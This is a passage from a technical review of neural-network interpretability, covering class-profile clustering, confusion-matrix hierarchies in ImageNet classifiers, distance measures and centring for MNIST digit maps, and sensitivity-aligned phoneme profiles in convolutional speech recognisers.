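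Other experiments with altered images support the role of pose. When Alsallakh and colleagues rotated the validation images by 90 degrees, accuracy fell by 55% for vehicles and 45% for hoofed mammals, which usually appear in one position in the training images. It fell by only 4% for invertebrates, which appear at many angles. Rotation changes everything in the image, so the test can't show that particular filters caused the errors. The researchers also looked more closely at strawberries, for which the four most relevant filters in inception-6 responded to red objects, dotted objects, objects with bumps, and natural objects with a triangular outline. Unripe strawberries and black-and-white images of strawberries did not activate the filter for red objects, and GoogLeNet often misclassified them.

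For some groups, such as devices, no filter responded very differently to members and non-members. Alsallakh and colleagues conclude that devices vary too much to share features, so the network develops features for the individual classes. Devices could still form a cluster in the layer's activations, because relevance is measured for one filter at a time, while the distance between class profiles adds up differences across all filters. If a hundred filters each responded slightly more to devices than to other objects, none would stand out in the map, but the devices could still be close together in a tree. Sejnowski and Rosenberg saw something similar in NETtalk, where most neurons had no obvious role but the tree separated vowels from consonants.

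### The same groups in the errors

The clearest evidence for the hierarchy came from the confusion matrices of several publicly available ImageNet classifiers. Alsallakh and colleagues reordered each matrix by similarity and always found two large blocks, one for natural objects such as plants and animals and the other for artefacts such as vehicles and devices. More than 98% of the errors fell inside these blocks. If the blocks were equal in size and the errors were random, about half would fall inside them. Within each block, smaller blocks held most of the errors.

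The researchers found the same grouping when they ordered the classes by WordNet, which does not depend on the classifier's errors. This matters because an algorithm that puts together the classes the classifier confuses will tend to produce blocks, so the 98% figure would mean less if it depended on that ordering alone.

The match with WordNet is far from perfect. Errors far from the diagonal often pointed to problems in the data, such as two classes for the same thing ("sunglass" and "sunglasses") or a class for an object and another for one of its parts (an airplane and a wing). Alsallakh and colleagues estimate that such problems affect about 5% of the classes. In these cases, the network's confusion is reasonable and the hierarchy is a poor standard for judging it. Later studies directly compare WordNet with the distances between class profiles.

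*Making Better Mistakes* (Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) measured the severity of an error by how far up WordNet one must go to find a group containing both the true class and the predicted one. Among well-known ImageNet networks, newer ones made far fewer errors, but the distribution of severity changed surprisingly little.

### Broad groups first, fine groups later

Alsallakh and colleagues also tracked how AlexNet's errors changed with training. Before training, the errors were spread evenly over the confusion matrix. After one epoch (one pass through the training images), the major blocks were already visible. In the second epoch, these blocks became clearer, and smaller groups appeared inside them. By the end of training, most of the remaining errors were between classes in narrow groups, such as breeds of dog.

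The response maps changed in a similar order. Filters in early layers settled within the first two epochs, while those in deeper layers kept changing longer. This suggested that the early layers were responsible for the broad groups, but the timing alone could not confirm it because a confusion matrix reflects the whole network.

To test the idea, the researchers trained a separate linear classifier on the activations of each layer, much as Kiani and colleagues had done with recordings from monkeys. Classifiers trained on early layers separated the broad groups almost as well as the network's output did, but separating narrow groups required deeper layers. This is a better test of a layer than looking for single filters, because a classifier can combine all of the layer's filters. However, the paper doesn't describe a classifier trained on raw pixels for comparison, so it's unclear how much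 of the separation was already present in the images.

The rule that fine distinctions need deep layers also has exceptions. GoogLeNet was less accurate than AlexNet on a few classes with simple features, such as "ping-pong ball" and "horizontal bar". A classifier trained on GoogLeNet's intermediate features did better on images of these classes than GoogLeNet's own output, so the later layers seem to have made the classes harder to distinguish.

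### Training AlexNet with the hierarchy

Alsallakh and colleagues then used these findings to change how AlexNet learns. A standard classifier has one loss, a number that measures how wrong the final output is, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. The researchers added losses based on groups of classes partway through the network.

Their patent application, *Visual Analytics System for Convolutional Neural Network Based Classifiers* (2019), describes the arrangement in more detail. An extra branch follows each of the first four convolutional layers and assigns the image to a group:

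| Branch after | Number of groups |
|---|---|
| Convolutional layer 1 | 3 (for example organisms, artefacts and food) |
| Convolutional layer 2 | 7 |
| Convolutional layer 3 | 13 |
| Convolutional layer 4 | 38 |

The researchers chose the groups that each layer could already separate best. During training, each branch sent its error back through the network, and the main branch added up the errors with different weights before adjusting the filters. After training, they removed the branches, leaving a network as complex as the original AlexNet.

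They report two error rates on the validation images. The top-1 error is the percentage of images for which the network's first guess is wrong, and the top-5 error is the percentage for which the correct class is not among its five best guesses. The top-1 error fell from 42.6% for standard AlexNet to 34.33% for the new version, and the top-5 error fell from 19.6% to 13.02%. The new version also learned quickly, reaching a top-5 error of 24.6% after four epochs.

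This is a very large gain for a change that doesn't make the finished network bigger. MatConvNet's *Pretrained models*, a list of networks for a popular research toolkit, gives errors of 34.2% and 12.9% for its copy of GoogLeNet, which it describes as performing slightly worse than expected. The extra losses brought AlexNet to about the level of this much deeper network.

### Did the hierarchy cause the gain?

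Alsallakh and colleagues attribute the improvement entirely to the hierarchy because the branches play no role after training. But the branches also changed the training in a way unrelated to the groups. In a deep network, the error signal from the output can become very weak by the time it reaches the early layers, and a loss in the middle gives those layers a stronger signal. The researchers themselves attribute the fast learning partly to this stronger signal.

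Other studies have added such losses without any hierarchy. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Training Deeper Convolutional Networks with Deep Supervision*, put a branch with the ordinary 1,000 classes after the fourth of eight convolutional layers, which lowered the top-1 error by 0.9 percentage points. In *The Shallow End* (2016), adding three extra outputs to a 50-layer network lowered its error by about half a point. These gains are much smaller than the 8.27 points for AlexNet, so the extra losses alone probably don't account for all of AlexNet's gain. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the networks and the number of branches were different.

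The baseline is another reason for caution, because Alsallakh and colleagues may have taken it from an existing model instead of training a standard AlexNet alongside the new one. MatConvNet lists exactly the same errors, 42.6% and 19.6%, for a copy of AlexNet imported from Caffe, the software they used for training. If the baseline did come from an existing model, other differences in training could have contributed to the gain. Such differences can matter. CNTK, Microsoft's deep learning toolkit, includes an AlexNet with errors of 40.1% and 17.7%. Its top-1 error is 2.5 points lower than the Caffe version's without any use of a hierarchy, though still far above 34.33%.

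A convincing experiment would train AlexNet four ways under the same settings: without branches, with branches for the ordinary classes, with branches for random groups of the same sizes, and with branches for the WordNet groups. Comparing the last two would show what the hierarchy's content contributed. Alsallakh and colleagues report no such comparison, and there seems to be no published replication of their result. Bertinetto and colleagues describe the method when reviewing earlier work but leave it out of their experiments.

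Random groups have produced mixed results elsewhere. *SEAL* (2025) concerns a different task, sorting unlabelled images into known and new classes. Replacing the true broad groups with random ones cut accuracy on a set of bird images from 66.2% to 30.3%. This shows that a wrong hierarchy can do harm, but not how much a correct one helps compared with none. In ordinary classification of 1,010 species, however, Bertinetto and colleagues found that a random hierarchy gave a lower top-1 error than the real one with several settings of their method, although the errors were much more severe when measured on the random hierarchy.

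### Other attempts to use a hierarchy

*HD-CNN* (2014) built a hierarchy into an image network before Alsallakh and colleagues did. Its network first estimates an image's broad group, then relies on specialist classifiers for the classes within each group. Alsallakh and colleagues report a larger improvement on ImageNet than HD-CNN's. *B-CNN* (2017) is closer to their design, with a branch for each level of a label tree. *Learn Class Hierarchy using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) instead puts an output layer and a loss for every level at the end of the network.

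The hierarchy can be based on visual similarity instead of a dictionary. *Evaluating Hierarchy-Aware Deep Learning for the Recognition of Tironian Notes* (2026) applies the HD-CNN approach to an ancient shorthand, using groups from a tree of visually similar symbols. This would avoid the problem of WordNet separating classes that look alike.

Whether a hierarchy improves accuracy seems to depend heavily on the method and the baseline. Brust and Denzler (2018), in *Integrating domain knowledge*, encoded the ImageNet classes according to WordNet and raised accuracy from 49.1% to 54.2%. The benefit was largest early in training, and the new network reached the baseline's final accuracy in about half as many steps. This resembles the fast learning of the modified AlexNet. But the baseline used mean squared error, a less common loss for classifiers, and even the improved network was less accurate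 than standard AlexNet, which reached 57.4%.

Bertinetto and colleagues started from cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, and did not meaningfully reduce top-1 error. In one of their methods, the training target gives partial credit to classes that are near the correct one in the hierarchy. Giving more credit made errors less severe but more frequent.

| Study | Change to the training | Top-1 error before | Top-1 error after |
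|---|---|---|---|
| Alsallakh and colleagues | Group losses after four layers | 42.6% | 34.33% |
| Wang and colleagues | One extra loss, no hierarchy | 34.7% | 33.8% |
| *The Shallow End* | Three extra losses, no hierarchy | 22.9% | about 22.4% |
| Brust and Denzler | Classes encoded by WordNet | 50.9% | 45.8% |
| Bertinetto and colleagues, 608 ImageNet classes | A little credit for related classes | 31.58% | 31.72% |
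| Bertinetto and colleagues, 608 ImageNet classes | More credit for related classes | 31.58% | 37.29% |

The errors in different rows are not directly comparable because the networks and some of the data differ. Still, the modified AlexNet has by far the largest gain, which makes the missing controls more important. The finding that early layers separate broad groups is about ordinary training and doesn't depend on what those controls would show.

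### CNNVis: clustering neurons instead of classes

A year before Blocks, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2016), in *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, had used the same class averages for a different purpose. Their program, CNNVis, groups neurons that respond alike across the classes. The distinction is easiest to see in a small table of average activations:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
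|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| Truck | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Frog | 0 | 1 | 5 |

Comparing the rows shows how similar the classes are. Automobile and truck are the closest pair, with a Euclidean distance of 4.6. Comparing the columns shows how similar the neurons are, and neurons 1 and 2 are the closest pair, at 1.4. CNNVis compares the columns using k-means or mean shift, clustering methods that produce groups without a tree.

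For each group of neurons, CNNVis can show a heat map with neurons as rows and classes as columns. It orders the neurons to maximize the summed cosine similarity between neighbours, much like the optimal leaf ordering of Bar-Joseph and colleagues but without a tree restricting the possible orders. The classes stay in the same order in every heat map so that users can compare groups of neurons. CNNVis therefore doesn't group the classes.

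This view is better for finding faults in a network. Liu and colleagues worked with experts who trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images in ten classes. Their standard network misclassified 11.33% of the test images. A version four times as wide misclassified 12.33%, and many neurons in its lower layers had nearly identical class averages, which suggested that some were redundant. A version a quarter as wide misclassified 17.39%. One of its neurons had similar averages for automobiles and trucks, so it was of little use for telling them apart.

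In another case, an expert had changed the loss and the output function, and training had stalled. CNNVis showed groups of neurons with an average activation of zero for all ten classes, and these neurons made up a larger share of the higher layers. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so an average of zero means the neuron was inactive for every image. The expert traced the problem to mostly negative weights, which kept the inputs to these neurons below zero and stopped them from learning. He added batch normalisation, which rescales the inputs, and the repaired network reached an error of 9.43%.

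## Handwritten digits: what the distance measure and centring change

Blocks and CNNVis kept the classes in a fixed order. Krug's maps of handwritten digits instead order the classes by the distances between their profiles, so the result can depend on how the analyst measures distance and whether they centre the profiles first. Digits are a convenient test case because there are only ten and most readers have a sense of which ones look alike.

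### Krug's digit maps

Krug trained two small networks on MNIST's 60,000 training images. One is fully connected, with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons, and classifies 96.07% of the 10,000 test images correctly. The other has two convolutional layers with 128 filters each and gets 98.25% right. Both use ReLU, so their hidden activations are never negative.

Krug uses the class-by-class map of the convolutional network, made with Euclidean distance and complete linkage, only to illustrate the method, and does not discuss which digits it groups together. The class-by-neuron map of the fully connected network gives some information about the groups, because its rows are sorted in the order 2, 0, 6, 1, 8, 9, 3, 5, 4, 7.

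Every group in a tree occupies consecutive rows, which rules out many groups, but adjacent rows are not necessarily similar. The digits 3 and 5 could be a pair, and so could 4 and 7. Although 4 and 9 look alike in many people's handwriting, they cannot be a pair because any group that contains both must also contain 3 and 5.

This order comes from adjusted values rather than plain averages. Krug centred the values and then multiplied each by a weight between 0 and 1. The weight is higher if a small change in the neuron's activation would strongly change the output for the predicted class. Without these weights, 4 and 9 might have been closer together.

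### Three distance measures

Let p_i be the average activation of neuron i in class profile p, and let p̄ be the mean of that profile over all its neurons. With all sums running over the neurons, the three most common distances between profiles p and q are:

- Euclidean distance: √( Σ (p_i − q_i)² )
- Cosine distance: 1 − Σ p_i q_i / √( Σ p_i² · Σ q_i² )
- Pearson correlation distance: 1 − Σ (p_i − p̄)(q_i − q̄) / √( Σ (p_i − p̄)² · Σ (q_i − q̄)² )

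Euclidean distance has no upper limit. Cosine distance depends only on the angle between two profiles, treated as vectors. It is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions, so multiplying a profile by a positive number doesn't change it. Pearson distance is cosine distance calculated after subtracting each profile's mean, so adding a constant to every neuron's activation doesn't change it either. Rosenberg used Pearson distance for NETtalk, and Kiani and colleagues used it for monkey neurons.

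The following table compares the profile (1, 2, 3) with three others:

| Other profile | Euclidean | Cosine | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4, 6), twice as large | 3.74 | 0 | 0 |
| (11, 12, 13), 10 added to each neuron | 17.32 | 0.05 | 0 |
| (3, 2, 1), reversed | 2.83 | 0.29 | 2 |

By Euclidean distance, the reversed profile is the closest of the three. By the other two measures, it is the farthest.

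Euclidean and cosine distance can rank pairs of classes differently only because profiles differ in length, meaning their distance from the origin. If every profile is scaled to length 1, the squared Euclidean distance between profiles p and q is 2 − 2 Σ p_i q_i, which is twice the cosine distance. Both measures then rank all pairs of classes in the same order.

The choice between them therefore depends on whether the overall strength of a response should count. A handwritten 1 usually contains less ink than an 8. If a layer responds more weakly to 1s for that reason, Euclidean distance will partly reflect the amount of ink. *Analysis of Evolving Cortical Neuronal Networks Using Visual Informatics* (2025) mapped simulated neuronal activity at several stages of development. Euclidean distance distorted the order of the stages, and cosine distance preserved it better. The paper attributes this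 to the fact that Euclidean distance is sensitive to the overall firing rate, while development mainly changed the relative activity of the neurons. If classes differ mainly in response strength, cosine distance would discard the difference of interest.

### Centring and its two variants

Some neurons are highly active for every class and can hide less active neurons that distinguish the classes better. To demonstrate this, Krug altered some activations in the fully connected digit network so that 20 neurons were highly active for all ten digits. In the map of plain averages, these neurons look highly active for every digit. After Krug centred the values, the map showed that the 20 neurons were less active than usual for 4 and 9 and more active than usual for 3 and 5.

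Centring subtracts a baseline from each neuron's class averages. Krug describes two possible baselines, the neuron's mean over all examples and its mean over the class profiles. They are equal if every class has the same number of examples, but can differ otherwise. Suppose class A has 900 examples and an average activation of 10, while class B has 100 examples and an average of 0. The mean over all examples is 9, which gives centred values of 1 and −9. The mean over the two profiles is 5, which gives 5 and −5.

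Krug uses the mean over the profiles by default because it takes less computation and prevents a very large class from dominating the baseline. But a small class then counts as much as a large one, so any error in its average affects the centred profiles of all classes. For MNIST, the choice hardly matters, because the digits have between 5,421 and 6,742 training images each.

Centring does not change Euclidean distance, because the baseline m cancels: (p − m) − (q − m) = p − q. Krug's class-by-class digit map would therefore look identical with or without centring.

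This no longer holds if the analyst weights the values after centring, as Krug did in the class-by-neuron map. If a neuron has an average of 10 for every class, and a weight of 1 for one class and 0.2 for another, the weighted values are 10 and 2 without centring. With centring, both are 0, which removes a difference that comes entirely from the weights.

### What centring does to cosine distance

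Krug shows how centring affects cosine distance with an example of three imaginary classes and two neurons. The class averages are (1.0, 1.2), (2.0, 1.0) and (1.4, 2.0). Their mean is (1.47, 1.40), so the centred profiles are (−0.47, −0.20), (0.53, −0.40) and (−0.07, 0.60).

| Pair | Euclidean, before and after centring | Cosine before centring | Cosine after centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.020 | 0.084 | 1.499 |
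| 1 and 3 | 0.894 | 0.004 | 1.290 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.166 | 0.121 | 1.685 |

Cosine distances are small before centring because no activation is negative. With two neurons, all the profiles lie in the same quarter of the plane, so the angle between any two is at most 90 degrees and their cosine distance is between 0 and 1. The same limit applies with any number of neurons, since a sum of products of non-negative numbers cannot be negative. Centring moves the origin to the middle of the profiles, which allows angles of up to 180 degrees and cosine distances of up to 2.

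Krug concludes that centring makes the classes easier to distinguish. Centring increases the gap between the smallest and largest cosine distances from 0.117 to 0.395, but it reduces the ratio of the largest to the smallest from more than 30 to 1.3. A heat map whose colours run from the smallest value to the largest would show the differences clearly in both cases.

Centring also doesn't change the order of the pairs in this example. Classes 1 and 3 are the closest pair in every column, and classes 2 and 3 are the farthest apart, so all three columns lead to the same groups.

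After centring, a cosine distance above 1 is normal and does not mean that the network treats two classes as opposites. Centred profiles always add up to zero, so they have to point in different directions. If n centred profiles have the same length, their average cosine distance is exactly n/(n − 1), which is 1.5 for three classes and 1.11 for the ten digits. Fully trained networks can approach the case in which every pair has this distance.

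### A case where the grouping changes

In other cases, the choice of measure does change which classes group together. Take p = (1, 1), q = (4, 4) and r = (1, 3):

| Pair | Euclidean | Cosine before centring | Cosine after centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| p and q | 4.24 | 0 | 1.90 |
| p and r | 2.00 | 0.11 | 0.78 |
| q and r | 3.16 | 0.11 | 1.61 |

Euclidean distance pairs p with r. Cosine distance before centring pairs p with q, because each has equal activation on both neurons and they differ only in strength. The mean of the three profiles is (2, 2.67), so p is below average on both neurons and q is above. After centring, p and q therefore point in nearly opposite directions, and p again pairs with r. Pearson distance can't be computed for any pair, because every pair includes p or q, which have no variation between their neurons, and the formula would divide by zero.

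All of these trees are valid. Before centring, cosine distance measures whether two classes activate neurons in the same proportions. After centring, it measures whether they deviate from the average response in the same way. A caption that mentions only "cosine distance" is therefore ambiguous.

### Why centred cosine distance is not Pearson distance

Krug's dissertation claims that cosine distance after centring equals Pearson correlation distance. Its derivation sets p̄ and q̄ to zero in the Pearson formula, on the grounds that centring has removed the means. But centring removes each neuron's mean over the classes, whereas p̄ is the mean of one class's profile over the neurons, so p̄ need not be zero. In Krug's example, the centred profile of class 1 is (−0.47, −0.20), which has a mean of −0.33.

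The same example contradicts the claim. With two neurons, subtracting a profile's own mean leaves two numbers of equal size and opposite sign, such as (−0.1, 0.1) for class 1, so the Pearson distance between any two profiles can only be 0 or 2. For Krug's three classes, it is 2 for classes 1 and 2, 0 for classes 1 and 3, and 2 for classes 2 and 3. The centred cosine distances for the same pairs are 1.499, 1.290 and 1.685.

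The two measures can also differ greatly in larger layers. Suppose a layer has three neurons and there are only two classes, with profiles (9, 1, 2) and (9, 2, 1). Their Pearson distance is 0.03, because the first neuron is far more active than the others in both. Centring sets the first neuron's value to zero in both profiles, leaving (0, −0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0.5, −0.5), which have a cosine distance of 2.

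Krug's claim is correct for the columns of a class-by-neuron map. Pearson distance between two neurons subtracts each neuron's mean over the classes, and centring on the class profiles does the same. Cosine distance after centring is therefore the same as Pearson distance for the columns, but not for the rows.

*Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026), which uses Pearson distance, avoids this confusion by stating that it centres each image's pattern but does not centre across images.

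### How the other classes affect the result

Before centring, the distance between two classes depends only on their own profiles. After centring, cosine distance also depends on which other classes are in the analysis, because they contribute to the baseline. This is easy to see if we remove class 2 from Krug's example or add a fourth class with the profile (7.6, 0.6):

| Classes in the analysis | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
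|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | – | 2 | – |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1.499 | 1.290 | 1.685 |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 0.019 | 0.106 | 0.211 |

The profiles of classes 1, 2 and 3 do not change between rows, but adding class 4 shrinks all the distances between them and makes 1 and 2 the closest pair instead of 1 and 3. The Euclidean and uncentred cosine distances between the original classes would not change.

This dependence can be useful. Krug suggests analysing a few similar classes separately, so that the baseline contains only what they have in common and their differences stand out. For digits, an analyst could centre 3, 5 and 8 on their own mean. The resulting distances would not be comparable with those from a map of all ten digits.

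Brain researchers have debated the same step. In *The consequences of subtracting the mean pattern in fMRI multivariate correlation analyses*, Garrido, Vaziri-Pashkam and colleagues (2013) examined subtracting each voxel's mean over all conditions before correlating the patterns (a voxel is a small cube of brain tissue in a scan). They simulated the responses of 100 voxels to faces and houses in two halves of an experiment. The two face patterns had a correlation of 0.7, and all other pairs had correlations of about 0.3.

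After the subtraction, the two house patterns correlated as strongly as the two face patterns, and faces and houses correlated negatively. This made houses appear to produce a distinctive, repeatable response, although the simulation had not included one. Garrido and colleagues also point out that subtracting the mean always makes two conditions perfectly opposite within the same data, as in the first row of the table above. With more conditions, the subtraction can change which pairs are most similar, especially if one condition varies much more than the others.

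They recommend skipping the step in most analyses but allow exceptions, such as when all the conditions have extremely high covariance. Class profiles from a ReLU layer may often be an exception, because they contain no negative values and can share many active neurons. This is a reason to centre them before using cosine distance, if the analyst reports which classes were in the baseline. Brain researchers also still use centring. *Neural Patterns Reveal Lateral Occipital Complex Representation of Ensemble Mean Orientation*, a 2026 brain-imaging study, subtracted each voxel's mean over six conditions before correlating the patterns.

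### What recent studies use

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have not settled on one measure. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* describes cosine similarity and Pearson correlation as the typical choices for comparing a network's responses to different images. *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) uses a method similar to Krug's. It averages networks' responses to between 275 and 2,115 images for each of 50 categories, then computes the cosine distances between the averages. It writes cosine distance as "1 − r", as Rosenberg did for Pearson distance, so readers can't tell from the formula alone which measure is meant.

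*The illusory simplicity of the feedforward pass* (2026) uses Pearson distance for recordings from monkeys but cosine distance for ResNet-18, an image classifier with 18 layers, and gives a technical reason for the choice. The researchers had reduced each layer to 1,000 dimensions with principal components analysis, which can rotate the coordinate system. Rotation preserves angles, and therefore cosine distance, but it can change Pearson distance because the mean of a profile's entries depends on the coordinates. However, principal components analysis usually begins by centring each neuron, so a cosine distance computed afterwards may be centred even if the analyst never chose to centre.

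*Comparing Computational Pathology Foundation Models using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2025) uses Euclidean distance for networks that analyse images of tissue, citing earlier work that found it more robust to noise than correlation-based distances. This argument is weaker for trained networks because their activations contain no recording noise.

Centring varies too. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which compares the internal representations of different networks, centres them across inputs by default.

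Another approach is to test several distance measures and keep the best one. *Adaptive stretching of representations across brain regions and deep learning model layers* does this for brain data on 16 moving, coloured stimuli, selecting the measure whose distances correlate best with the arrangement the experimenters intended. This is reasonable for finding a sensitive measure, but it would be circular for judging a digit classifier. If an analyst chooses a measure because it places 4 beside 9, that placement is no longer evidence that the network has learned a sensible similarity.

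### How many examples an average needs

Class profiles also depend on how many examples the analyst averages. Krug tested this with two versions of MNIST in which each digit is in an enlarged frame of 56 by 56 pixels. The digit is always in the centre in the padded version and at a random position in the shifted one. Krug analyzed the shifted images both as they were and after aligning them by the point that most affected the network's prediction.

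The subsets ranged from a single image to 56.2% of a class, or about 3,370 images. For each size, Krug drew 100 random subsets and compared the resulting profiles and distances with those from the full classes. Krug also inspected the average input images by eye. For the digit 0, the following subsets looked nearly or fully identical to the average of the whole class:

| Images of the digit 0 | Share of the class | Approximate number of images |
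|---|---|---|
| Centred | 1% | 60 |
| Shifted, then aligned | 10% (already very similar at 1.8%) | 600 (110) |
| Shifted, not aligned | 56.2% | 3,370 |

The digit 2 required more images than 0 because people write it in more varied ways. One sentence in the dissertation says that greater variation requires fewer examples, but this contradicts the results and is probably a slip.

The distance measure mattered for the shifted images that Krug had not aligned. Their class averages were similar blurs that differed mainly in brightness. Euclidean distance could still separate the averages by brightness, but the cosine distances were tiny and nearly equal, and Krug needed many more images to estimate them adequately.

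Krug used TIMIT, a collection of speech recordings whose phoneme classes have between 99 and 23,556 examples, to test whether large classes need more examples than small ones. Small and large classes needed roughly the same number, so Krug recommends a fixed number of examples per class instead of a fixed percentage. That number depends on the data and on how exact the profile has to be.

Basic statistics explains this result. If a neuron's activations within a class have a standard deviation of s, the average of m random examples typically differs from the true average by about s/√m, regardless of the size of the class. The typical error is 13% of s with 60 examples and 4% with 600.

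These errors also make classes look farther apart than they are. On average, each of the two classes being compared adds Σ s_i²/m, summed over the neurons, to the squared Euclidean distance between their estimated profiles. In a layer of 128 neurons that all have a standard deviation of 1, two classes with identical true profiles would appear about 5 apart with ten examples each and about 0.5 apart with 1,000 each. If class sizes are very uneven, the smallest classes can therefore look isolated just because their averages are less precise.

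*The illusory simplicity of the feedforward pass* deals with this problem in its monkey recordings by using the same number of trials for every image, ten for one monkey and seven for the other. It repeats the random selection 1,000 times and averages the resulting distances. An analyst could treat class profiles in the same way, but no class could contribute more examples than the smallest class has. In TIMIT, each draw would use only 99 of the largest class's 23,556 examples.

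## Speech recognition: phoneme maps from layer to layer

MNIST digits are centred in their images, so the average over a class keeps much of the digit's shape, but speech sounds have no fixed position in a recording. Between 2018 and 2021, Krug and colleagues adapted class profiles to speech recognisers and mapped how a network arranges English sounds from layer to layer.

The networks are based on Wav2Letter, a convolutional network that turns speech into letters. The input is a spectrogram, which shows how strong each frequency is at each moment. Here it has 128 frequency bands and a new time step every 8 milliseconds. Each letter prediction depends on 206 time steps, about 1.7 seconds of speech, which usually contain several sounds besides the relevant one.

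The training data contain the correct sequence of letters but not when each one occurs, so the network can output an "a" somewhat before or after the speaker says it.

### Aligning the examples

In *Introspection for convolutional automatic speech recognition*, Krug and Stober (2018) wanted to average all the stretches of speech that a network had classified as the same letter. But the sound can occur at a different point in each stretch, so a plain average would weaken its features, just as averaging images would weaken the features of objects that appear in different places.

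Suppose a filter responds to the burst of a "t", and two recordings produce the feature maps (0, 8, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 8, 0). Their average is (0, 4, 0, 4, 0). If the analyst shifts both maps to centre the burst before averaging, the result is (0, 0, 8, 0, 0).

To find the right shift without knowing where the sound is, Krug and Stober assumed that it occurs where the input most affects the prediction. The usual measure of this effect is sensitivity, also called saliency:

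s = ∂N / ∂a,

where N is the value of the most active output neuron before the network converts its outputs to probabilities, and a is one activation in the layer under study. A large positive or negative s means that a small change in this activation would change the prediction a lot.

*Analyzing and Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition* (2021) describes the final version of the procedure. For each stretch of speech, it finds the time at which |s| · a is largest and shifts the stretch to put that time at the centre. It crops whatever extends past one end and fills the gap at the other with zeros. Krug and Stober (2020) point out in *Gradient-Adjusted Neuron Activation Profiles for Comprehensive Introspection of Convolutional Speech Recognition Models* that a prediction can be highly sensitive to inactive neurons, so the procedure multiplies the size of the sensitivity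 s by the activation a. It averages neighbouring sensitivities first, so that a single stray value is less likely to determine which time is centred.

The first cluster maps of these networks were made without alignment. In *Neuron Activation Profiles for Interpreting Convolutional Speech Recognition Models*, Krug used "time-independent" profiles, which sorted the averaged values of each feature map by size. Sorting removes timing from the comparison, but Krug sorted after averaging, so this could not restore features that averaging had blurred.

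### Weighting activations by sensitivity

Krug's map of digits and neurons and the phoneme maps both use weights computed from these sensitivities. For each class, the method averages the absolute sensitivities of the aligned examples and rescales the averages so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. It then multiplies the centred class profile by these weights.

For example, four neurons might have average sensitivities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, which gives the weights 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Multiplying a centred profile of (6, 4, −2, 3) by these weights gives (0, 1, −1, 3). The first neuron differed most from its baseline but now contributes nothing. This weighting resembles Sanger's contribution analysis of NETtalk, except that Krug's weights don't reflect whether an activation helps or harms the prediction.

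The weights differ from class to class, so two phonemes with similar activations can still be far apart on the map if the network is sensitive to different neurons for each. The phoneme maps therefore measure both activation and sensitivity.

### Testing the alignment on digits and phonemes

Krug first tested the alignment on the randomly shifted MNIST digits, which average to shapeless blurs without it. After alignment, the round shape of the 0 and the single stroke of the 1 were visible, and the 3 and 4 became clear once Krug centred the averages.

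Some digits still caused problems. The network seemed to recognise 7s either by the lower end of the diagonal stroke or by the point where the two strokes meet. The alignment centred some images on one point and some on the other, so the average contained two overlapping 7s. The same mixing can happen whenever the network uses several features for one class. The average 9 was unrecognisable. Krug suspects that the network had learned features for the digits 0 to 8 and classified everything else as a 9, but did not test this.

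Krug checked the alignment against TIMIT, whose annotations give the time of every phoneme. The check required networks that predict phonemes instead of letters, because a letter can stand for several sounds. One network had 12 layers, and another had five convolutional layers and an output layer.

| | Shallow network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted phoneme at the centre before alignment | 3.7% | 3.6% |
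| Predicted phoneme at the centre after alignment | 59.3% | 38.8% |
| Predicted phoneme within 16 ms of the centre | 80.3% | 58.6% |
| Average distance from the phoneme | 26 ms | 37 ms |
| Errors per training recording | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| Errors per test recording | 15.13 | 15.80 |

An error here is one inserted, missing or wrong phoneme. Alignment could have reached at most 93.6%, because the other stretches of speech did not contain the predicted phoneme.

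The averages were less blurred than the low starting figures suggest. Krug found that the deep phoneme network made its predictions at a fairly constant offset from the sounds, and a constant shift does not blur an average. Aligning the network's inputs moved the averaged patterns but otherwise changed them little. Alignment helped more in a network that predicted letters, where the average inputs for "a" and "t" looked almost the same before alignment and clearly different afterwards.

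Krug attributes the deep network's worse alignment to overfitting, meaning that it had memorised training examples instead of learning general features. The error rates only weakly support this explanation, because both networks did far better on the training data than on the test data, and their test errors differed by only about 4%. The deep network also had more possible wrong positions, because its predictions depend on 206 time steps and the shallow network's on 96, according to the filter sizes that Krug lists.

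Krug recommends using already aligned data where possible. TIMIT's annotations could have supplied the positions for the phoneme maps directly. Comparing maps made with annotated and estimated positions would show how much the alignment affects the phoneme groups.

### Three networks that predict letters

Krug then used cluster maps to look for phonemes inside networks that output letters. This is a harder test than mapping phonemes in a phoneme recogniser, because the training data has no phoneme labels. To have a case with a known answer, Krug also built networks in which a particular layer should represent phonemes well.

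There were three networks, all with 12 layers:

- The letter model learned to predict letters from the start.
- The frozen model took its first five layers from the shallow phoneme network. Krug added seven new layers on top and trained only those to predict letters.
- The fine-tuned model began as a copy of the frozen model, and Krug then trained nearly all of it further on letters.

The pre-training helped slightly with the task itself. On the test recordings, the letter model made 8.87 errors per recording, the frozen model 8.07 and the fine-tuned model 7.83.

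The classes in the maps are 60 phonemes, including pauses and the brief closures before sounds such as "p" and "k". Krug clustered them using Euclidean distance and complete linkage, and measured cluster quality with the silhouette score. Krug expected the best clusters in layer 5 of the two pre-trained models, because it was the deepest layer that had learned to predict phonemes.

### The silhouette score

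The silhouette score compares how close each class is to its own cluster and to the nearest other cluster. For class i, it is

s_i = (b_i − a_i) / max(a_i, b_i),

where a_i is the mean distance to the other classes in its cluster and b_i is the mean distance to the classes in the nearest other cluster. A class that is alone in its cluster scores 0 by convention. The score of the whole clustering is the mean over all classes. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a value near 1 means that the clusters are compact and far apart.

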